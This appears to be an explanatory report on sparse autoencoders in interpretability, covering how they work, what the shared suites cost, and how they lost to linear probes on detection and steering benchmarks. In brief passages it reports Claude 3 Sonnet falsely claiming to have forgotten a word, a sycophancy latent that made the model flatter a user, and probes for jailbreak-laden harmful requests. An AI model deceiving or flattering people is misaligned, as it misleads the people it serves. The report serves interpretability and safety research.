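# How investment in shared interpretability tools encourages new uses for sparse autoencoders after setbacks

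## Sparse autoencoders and what repurposing means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into terms that people may be able to read. It is among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive, so from 2024 a few companies and universities trained large collections, known as suites, and released them for free. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone browse some of the results. In 2025 several teams found that simpler methods did better than SAEs on practical tasks, and around the same time other researchers began to argue that SAEs were good for different tasks. The suites may have encouraged these new uses, since people who already have a tool tend to look for things to do with it, but the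 new uses might have appeared anyway.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers stand for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the exact arithmetic but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

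Each neuron contributes one number to the list. Finding what makes that number large usually doesn't reveal a single meaning, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

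The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions that barely overlap, and this works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions: activations split into independent features, each feature is a direction whose length gives its strength, few features are active at a time, and there are more features than dimensions. This is a hypothesis, and He and colleagues cite counterexamples. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

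Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model with readable neurons from the start, and concluded that the approach was not viable. They illustrate the problem with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favors the neuron that fires in two situations, which is harder to interpret, so anyone who wants readable parts has to extract them after training.

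### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, and the decoder tries to get $\mathbf{x}$ back:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

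The SAE learns the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative responses to zero, and in some versions weak ones too. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call a dictionary entry a *latent*, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts the model is thought to use. Older papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that the two match.

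Training adjusts the SAE to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary, weighted by $\lambda$. In early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty). Gemma Scope instead penalizes the number of nonzero latents (the L0 penalty) and gives each latent a learned threshold below which it is set to zero, a design called JumpReLU. During training, Llama Scope uses no penalty and keeps only the K largest values.

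A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and an SAE has four latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which people later find are active on text about cats, French, cooking and contracts, respectively. A sentence about omelettes produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). The encoder, here with no offsets, measures how far the activations point along each direction and gets 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 0. If every positive score went through, the decoder would count the same content twice and return (2.4, 3.2), a squared error of 4. With a threshold of 1.8, only "cooking" stays active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 2.0 and returns (1.2, 1.6), with no error. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the penalty counts active latents, the loss is 0.1. "Cats" at 1.2 plus "French" at 1.6 would also rebuild the activations perfectly, but the loss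 would be 0.2 because two latents are active.

If the activations shift slightly, to (1.3, 1.5), "cooking" scores 1.98 and the decoder returns about (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is about 0.02, so the loss is about 0.12, still less than the 0.2 for the exact reconstruction that uses two latents. Training therefore favours the simpler, slightly wrong description, and anyone who looks only at the latents misses the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

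The SAE is trained without labels, so the cooking latent would come out of training only as number 3. Researchers name a latent by looking at the passages on which it is most active and guessing what they share. Because a suite holds millions of latents, they may have another language model do the guessing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats such a name as a hypothesis that still needs testing on new text.

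### Probes, steering, transcoders and baselines

Unlike an SAE, a *linear probe* starts with a concept that someone already has in mind. A researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, records the model's activations on both, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that is positive for the first group and negative for the second. With labelled texts about cooking, the toy model's probe would have weights close to (0.6, 0.8). Fitting a probe takes little compute, but it needs labels and a decision about what to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) makes the same distinction across the whole field. Some methods split the model into parts and then interpret them, while others start with a concept and look for the part that matches. The two approaches can be combined by fitting a probe to an SAE's latents instead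 of the raw activations.

*Steering* changes what a model writes by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The formula in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{d}$ the direction for a concept and $\alpha$ the strength; a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. The direction can come from an SAE or, more simply, from the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent for sycophantic praise. When they held it at five times its highest observed value, the model congratulated a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses".

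A *transcoder* has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it predicts the output of a model component from that component's input instead of rebuilding its own input. In Llama Scope that component is the MLP, the block in each layer where the neurons sit. A transcoder can therefore replace a step of the model's computation, and researchers can trace how latents in one layer feed latents in the next. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs for finding latents tied to some behaviour and transcoders for tracing these chains of latents, called circuits.

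A *baseline* is the simpler or better-established method that a new one has to beat on the same task. A new method can look better than it is if researchers don't look hard enough for a strong baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on SAE latents. The team had wanted SAEs to win, and admitted in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* to having been "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to a similar effect in text classification, where SAE classifiers look good against a baseline that reads only the last token but less good against one that uses the whole passage. They add that baselines cannot explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in models and data.

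### What SAEs were for

The biggest hope for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was that researchers could list every feature a model has, explain its computations in those terms, and so guarantee that it will not do something dangerous such as deceive people. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, discussed this goal as "enumerative safety". They called it an ambitious dream and hoped that their technique was a step towards it. The goal only makes sense if a model has a definite set of features to list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the post that launched the first big suite of SAEs, expressed the hope that an SAE would do its job best by finding "the actual underlying features that the language model uses".

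Other hopes were closer to engineering. Bricken and colleagues listed things a good decomposition would allow, including watching for a particular feature, changing behaviour predictably by turning features up or down, and showing that a model relies on some property of its input. Lieberum and colleagues wrote of fixing hallucinations, explaining unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. Templeton and colleagues hoped to know reliably whether a model was lying, and they had a small demonstration. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet would respond that it had, although a model of its kind cannot forget a word on request. When they turned up a latent for openness and honesty, it answered accurately instead. But they wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly were.

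The people who promoted SAEs hedged from the start, so it would be unfair to say they promised a finished lie detector. But they did name detection, steering and debugging as tasks, and all three can be tested. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope, later reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve the ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. By then the researchers also doubted that a set of "true concepts" exists to be found.

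### The main dates

- **August 2024.** Google DeepMind publishes the Gemma Scope paper, having released the suite on 31 July. It covers every layer of two models from the open Gemma 2 family and selected layers of a third.
- **October 2024.** A group led from Fudan University in Shanghai publishes Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.
- **March 2025.** Smith and colleagues announce that they are deprioritising fundamental SAE research, after SAEs lost to linear probes at detecting harmful requests and other teams reported similar disappointments.
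- **December 2025.** Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) introduces a much larger suite for the Gemma 3 models. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, is dated September and gives as its reason a surge of recent work using SAEs to study models and trace circuits.
- **May 2026.** The Qwen Team's paper on Qwen-Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, appears. Alibaba Cloud had announced the suite with a report dated April.

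The December entry is unusual because the team that released this larger suite had stepped back from SAE research in March. Its announcement repeated that this research was no longer a priority.

### What counts as repurposing

In this report, repurposing a method means proposing a new task for it after it has disappointed on the one people first promoted it for. The term applies whether or not the person proposing the new task is trying to rescue the method, and the method may be exactly right for that task.

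Ordinary refinement improves a method without changing its task. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs further on chat data to close the gap with linear probes, and closed about half of it. Gemma Scope 2 uses a training technique called Matryoshka, which Google DeepMind says fixes certain flaws found in the first suite. Neither is repurposing, because the SAEs are still meant to do the same task.

Repurposing is harder to distinguish from discovering a use that was always likely. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) start from the negative results and argue that SAEs, even if they are weaker at acting on known concepts, are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Finding surprises inside a language model was always a likely use, since Google DeepMind had already mentioned in its July 2024 launch post that the method reveals structure the researchers did not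 predict. Finding out which themes in a headline attract readers, one of Peng and colleagues' examples, is a better candidate for repurposing because it uses an SAE to study the world rather than the model, and nothing like it is on Bricken and colleagues' list. Even so, Smith and colleagues mentioned generating hypotheses from labelled text as a promising sign in the same post that announced their retreat, so somebody had thought of this use before the disappointment was complete.

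Qwen-Scope also mixes old and new uses. Its steering experiments return to an old one, since steering was among the original hopes for SAEs. Using latents to check whether two benchmarks test the same abilities, or to shape a model's further training, looks more like a change of task, though the Qwen Team presents it as an extension of SAE work, not as a response to setbacks.

Sorting the cases this way shows what changed and when, but not why. New uses may have appeared after the suites were released because researchers had free tools and looked for ways to use them. Researchers might also have noticed the method's strengths eventually anyway, or the failures of 2025 might have suggested better tasks. To separate these explanations, we have to ask whether researchers who knew how to train SAEs and knew their weaknesses, but had no shared suites to download, would still have looked for the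 new uses.

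## What the shared suites cost to build and to keep

Researchers without a shared suite could still train their own SAEs, and a small one takes very little computing. *Aligned Training* (2026), a study of how to get better latents, trained each SAE on 50 million tokens in about 13 minutes on one H100, a graphics chip common in data centres. At that rate, 2,000 SAEs would take one chip 18 days. Google DeepMind also released about 2,000 SAEs in Gemma Scope, but making them took more than a fifth of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Many of Gemma Scope's dictionaries were larger, and each was trained on at least 80 times as much text.

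The cost of working without a shared suite therefore depends on what a researcher wants to study. A student can afford to train SAEs on one layer of a small model, but covering every layer of a capable model takes the resources of a company or a well-funded university group. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, calls computing cost a major barrier to wider use of SAEs.

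### How builders make a suite

The builders start by running the language model on ordinary text and recording its activations. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for the largest. Each token has 3,584 activations at the end of each layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the team stored each activation as a 32-bit (four-byte) number. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, or more than 20 million gigabytes.

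The team could have avoided most of this by running the model again whenever it needed activations. But it wanted to be able to retrain with different settings, and it calculated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

The builders then train a separate SAE for each site in each layer, a site being a place where they read the activations. Gemma Scope has three sites per layer: the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. For each site the team trained several versions with different sparsity penalties, so that users could choose between a shorter description and a more accurate one. The main release has over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each version is counted separately.

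Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process each batch of 4,096 tokens with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, which was hard to sustain, so Lieberum and colleagues wrote a server system that let several training runs share one stream of data.

The finished latents then need labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that automates labelling and scores the results with tests that are cheaper than earlier ones. Even so, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, put the cost of automated interpretation at up to thousands of dollars, and they sampled only 64 latents from each of their own SAEs when evaluating them. Labelling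 also takes time. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, and the company's demo page then gave 26 January 2026 as the expected date for the last uploads and labels.

The last step is hosting. The weights of Gemma Scope 2 are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page there has instructions for loading them with SAELens, a software library that also works with many other SAEs. Neuronpedia hosts the labels and example passages, and runs some of the models so that visitors can try their own text.

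### The size of the suites

The four large suites differ in what they cover, which makes a plain count of SAEs a poor guide to their cost.

| Suite | Models | Contents | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, selected layers of 27B | More than 400 SAEs in the main release, over 2,000 in all | More than 30 million latents; about 20 pebibytes stored |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs, counting transcoders | About 21 million latents |
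| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and some multi-layer models | Over 1 trillion parameters trained; about 110 petabytes stored |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of SAEs, 544 in all | 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE |

Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer and two dictionary sizes. Zhengfu He and colleagues released it partly to save others from training the same SAEs again. In *Qwen-Scope*, a group is a set of SAEs, one for each layer of a model, and every SAE reads only the residual stream.

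Gemma Scope 2 stored about five times as much data as its predecessor, according to Google DeepMind. For every layer of the ten models, the suite provides each kind of SAE and transcoder in two widths and two levels of sparsity, and at four depths it offers a wider choice, with up to a million latents. It also has dictionaries that span several layers at once. These are especially resource-intensive because a latent may need a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, Google DeepMind started them from the weights of finished single-layer models and used code that skips inactive latents. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders, which trace computations through all layers, only for the two smallest model sizes.

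Neuronpedia's collection is tiny compared with what the builders recorded, because it keeps only samples of the activations. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) listed more than 4 terabytes of data on 11 models, with over 60 million latents and other concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. By autumn 2026 the collection had passed 5 terabytes.

### A price for Gemma Scope

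Google has published Gemma Scope's computing in relative terms. Besides the comparison with GPT-3, Lieberum and colleagues gave it as about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B itself. Christopher Potts, a computer scientist at Stanford, turned the GPT-3 figure into dollars in 2026. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Potts assumed chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, working at half that speed in practice:

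$$\frac{6.3\times10^{22}}{1\times10^{14}} = 6.3\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 175{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At cloud prices of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the total is $210,000 to $350,000, or about one cent for each of the 30 million latents.

The assumption of half speed is reasonable, since Lieberum and colleagues report almost exactly that speed for their 131,000-latent example. But Potts assumed 16-bit arithmetic and noted that Gemma Scope probably used 32-bit, which it did. Chips are usually slower at 32-bit, so the real figure may be higher.

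Potts left out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and the cost of storing them. Running Gemma may add little. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so one pass of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.2% of the total, if the builders record all the layers in that pass. Storage could cost much more for anyone who had to rent it. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month, more than Potts's whole estimate. Google has its own data centres and presumably pays far less, and it may not have stored all the activations at the same time.

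The estimate also excludes labelling, hosting and wages. The Gemma Scope paper lists ten authors and acknowledges many other people. Potts's figure is therefore best read as a rough price for repeating the SAE training when the method is already known.

### What a linear probe costs

Both Gemma Scope papers describe SAEs as resource-intensive compared with probes, and parameter counts illustrate the difference. Ghilardi and colleagues calculated that one SAE for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 times as many latents as the layer has activations, has about 1.07 billion parameters. The layer has 4,096 activations, so a linear probe on it has 4,096 weights and one offset, which makes the SAE about 260,000 times larger.

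It also has 131,072 latents, each with one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder, so a single direction is no bigger than a probe. Training is expensive because the SAE learns all the latents together, from a great deal of text, before anyone knows which will be useful. Potts argues that thousands or even millions of small supervised models are in many respects cheaper to train than one large SAE. This holds where labelled examples exist. A team that wants to detect one known kind of request has little financial reason to train an SAE from scratch.

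### Sunk, recurring and reusable costs

Google can't recover the computing time and disk space it has already used, however many people download the weights. The stored activations also have little use once training is over. Gemma Scope 2's trillion parameters would fit in about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, while the data used to produce them took up 110 petabytes.

Hosting and maintenance costs continue for as long as the tools stay online. Storing files is easier than letting users test a latent on new text, which requires running the language model again. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering experiments to reduce the load on its GPUs. It doesn't offer live testing for everything, and visitors who want it for Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* are asked to contact the team.

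People cost more than servers, at least in Neuronpedia's early days. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a funding request posted on Manifund in early 2024, Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, asked for $250,000 to run the platform for a year. Servers and databases accounted for $3,000 to $5,000 a month, and most of the rest was for taxes and Lin's living costs. Lin has since called the request outdated, and at the time the platform was hosting data for GPT-2 Small, a very small model. Still, a year of upkeep on that budget would cost about as much as the low end of Potts's estimate for Gemma Scope. Software also needs maintenance even when nobody is adding features. Before Lin released the code in March 2025, the team put most major changes on hold for two months to clean up and document it.

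Some of the work paid for in the first suites makes later ones cheaper to build. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind adapted the training code and tutorial from the first suite, and kept its learning rate, batch size and arrangement of chips for single-layer models. Along with Llama Scope, He and colleagues published their training and visualization code. Knowledge of what works also spreads through papers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, trained on 14 Nvidia H20 chips, and reports several of the same training settings as Gemma Scope.

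Neuronpedia's code may be the most reusable piece, because much of it doesn't depend on SAEs. Researchers can export their data in its format and load it into a local copy of the site. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million ordinary neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads that people can look up. If researchers gave up on SAEs, the platform would lose a large part of its content but remain quite useful.

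### Why the weights lose value

An SAE fits one layer of one model. Each model learns its own directions during training, so a direction that represents Chinese text in Qwen3-8B has no particular meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE trained on one would still run on the other without an error message, because both models have 4,096 activations at the end of each layer, but its latents would be meaningless.

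New models therefore need new SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 came out less than 17 months after Gemma Scope, and in June 2026 Neuronpedia added David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4. The old SAEs still work as well as they ever did on the old models, which may be enough for studying how language models do addition. But many questions require the latest models, especially questions about behaviour that only appears in more capable ones. According to Google DeepMind, ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, was also due to replace the 2024 Gemma Scope suite with Gemma Scope 2.

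SAEs trained on a base model, which simply continues text, mostly still work after the common step of training that model further into a chat model. A standard test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Lieberum and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model worsened its predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

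Zhengfu He and colleagues found much the same with 4,000 chat histories and Llama-3.1-8B, except at the last layer. In one middle layer, the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and only 0.090 in the chat model, although they warn that chat text may be easier to predict from damaged activations. Their SAEs, trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, also worked fairly well on longer ones. At the end of 8,192-token documents, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data.

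SAEs can miss information even when they raise prediction loss only slightly. Base-model SAEs looked worse when Lieberum and colleagues measured how much of the chat model's activations they failed to reconstruct. The team guessed that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds a few new ones that barely affect next-token predictions. Those new features might matter to someone studying refusals. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues' SAEs got better at detecting harmful requests after further training on chat data. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind started the chat SAEs from the base ones and trained them on the chat models' own responses, which was quicker than training from scratch.

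### Cheaper training

Neighbouring layers of a model tend to have similar activations, so training a separate SAE for each one repeats a lot of work. Ghilardi and colleagues grouped similar layers and trained one SAE per group. If $A$ is the cost of producing the activations, $T$ the cost of training one SAE, $L$ the number of layers and $G$ the number of groups, the saving is

$$\Delta(G) = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

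Grouping 24 layers into 12 groups would save 50% of the compute if producing the activations took none, and 40% if it took as much as training six SAEs. On three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, the method cut training compute by up to half and made reconstruction slightly worse. It also worked better than giving every layer a smaller SAE. On the largest model, splicing in the grouped SAEs raised prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller ones.

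Grouping layers by similarity mattered less than the sharing itself. On the smallest model, evenly spaced groups harmed prediction less than groups chosen by similarity. The models are also very small by current standards, and a suite made this way would be worse for comparing one layer with the next.

Other methods could reduce different costs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes a single SAE that works at several levels of sparsity, which would remove the need for the extra versions that took Gemma Scope from 400 SAEs to 2,000. The study took about 20 days of computing on one H100, including preliminary experiments. To label latents, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain each one directly from its decoder direction, without collecting example passages. The model can also explain latents from SAEs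 it was not trained on. But its training depends on good existing labels, which came from Neuronpedia and were expensive to produce, so past spending on labels helps make new ones cheaper.

The simplest way to cut the cost of training an SAE is to use less text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and concluded that many purposes need far less data than researchers usually use. Claims about a particular latent are the exception. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, the amount used in the 13-minute runs. Two groups that each train an SAE on less text may both get one that works, but they can't assume that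 they are looking at the same latents. A shared suite gives them the same latents, and anyone who doubts a published claim about one can download the same weights and check it.

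## How public weights exposed the method's weaknesses

By the end of March 2025, eight months after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, three teams had used its weights to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and SAEs did worse in all three comparisons. Two other groups trained their own SAEs and found that an SAE can score well on the usual quality measures even when the SAE, or the model it describes, is largely random.

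### Finding a known concept

The most common test was to classify texts by whether they contain some concept. Researchers usually score such a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on recognising harmful requests that look different from those in the training data, a task on which they expected SAEs to do well. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few readable latents would be less able to learn accidental patterns than a dense probe, which uses every activation. Their 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply. Others were made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained.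 A further 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and rewordings that were absent from the probes' training data.

The dense probe, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single Gemma Scope latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents could, and using five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe. But the sparse probes' scores fell more on unfamiliar prompts than the dense probe's did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

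Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise any better than a dense one, in which case the experiment tested a guess about classifiers. Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded this, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should do better. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that slightly worse performance would have been fine but a large gap suggests that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

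Marks's objection about sparse classifiers does not apply to another of the team's results. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes did almost as well as ordinary ones on familiar prompts, but their AUC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower, so the reconstruction had lost useful information.

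Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and discard the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar approach, using a language model instead of people. It helped on two of three tasks, raising the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, but the losses they were trying to repair were much larger.

That was a small part of their study, which covered 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes as an added option, to see how much SAEs help someone who already has the other tools. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113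 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test data, they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

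Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole passage too, and the share fell to 8.7%.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on a task that seemed to favor them. Its 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept already had a matching latent. A language model wrote passages that did or didn't contain each concept. At detecting the concepts, the SAE latents averaged an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for the difference between the average activations on positive and negative examples. Even a classifier that only counted words got 0.914.

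The labels caused much of this failure. When Wu and colleagues ignored Neuronpedia's labels and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the average score rose to 0.917. They acknowledged that automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas. But choosing latents this way requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can score slightly higher by computing the difference in averages.

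### Steering with the same suite

Wu and colleagues also tested steering. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent response that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, as when a response keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question. SAEs averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894. Most other ways of adding a direction to the activations also did badly. Using the difference in averages as the direction scored 0.239, and using the direction from a linear probe scored only 0.098, though a new method that Wu and colleagues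 trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543.

The latents that were best at detection were slightly worse for steering than those chosen using Neuronpedia's labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered the explanation that some latents mainly respond to what the model has just read, while others mainly affect what it writes next. Labels usually come from the text that activates a latent, so they give little information about its effect on the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Amplifying a hair latent in a later layer produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

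To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues turn a latent up strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then measure how likely the model becomes to produce the words that the latent's direction favours. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. They discarded latents with low scores and reran the AxBench steering test on two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

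| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, rerun with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The improvement is real, but the headline figure of two to three times overstates the effect of selection. At layer 31, most of the gain appeared before Arad and colleagues discarded any latents. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. The selected score is also an average over only the latents that passed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover the full list of concepts. In a related experiment, even a much looser threshold removed about 60% of latents. So the study shows that some latents steer well and that researchers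 can find them with little compute, but the latent for a particular concept may be among those discarded.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels instead in *Steering LLMs?*. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. On several of the sites, the 50 best matches steered about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA models, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in products, but they see it as a good way for researchers to check that a label is right.

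Their matches also depend on choosing concepts that suit the SAE, so neither reply overturns the original ranking for a user who already has a concept in mind. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual approach of picking the latents with the highest statistical scores still misses some of the best ones for steering.

### Random models and random SAEs

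A more basic worry is that an SAE might score well without having found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random parameters, whose activations contain no learned concepts. They had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the labels predicted where each latent was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar whether the model was trained or random. They fell to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

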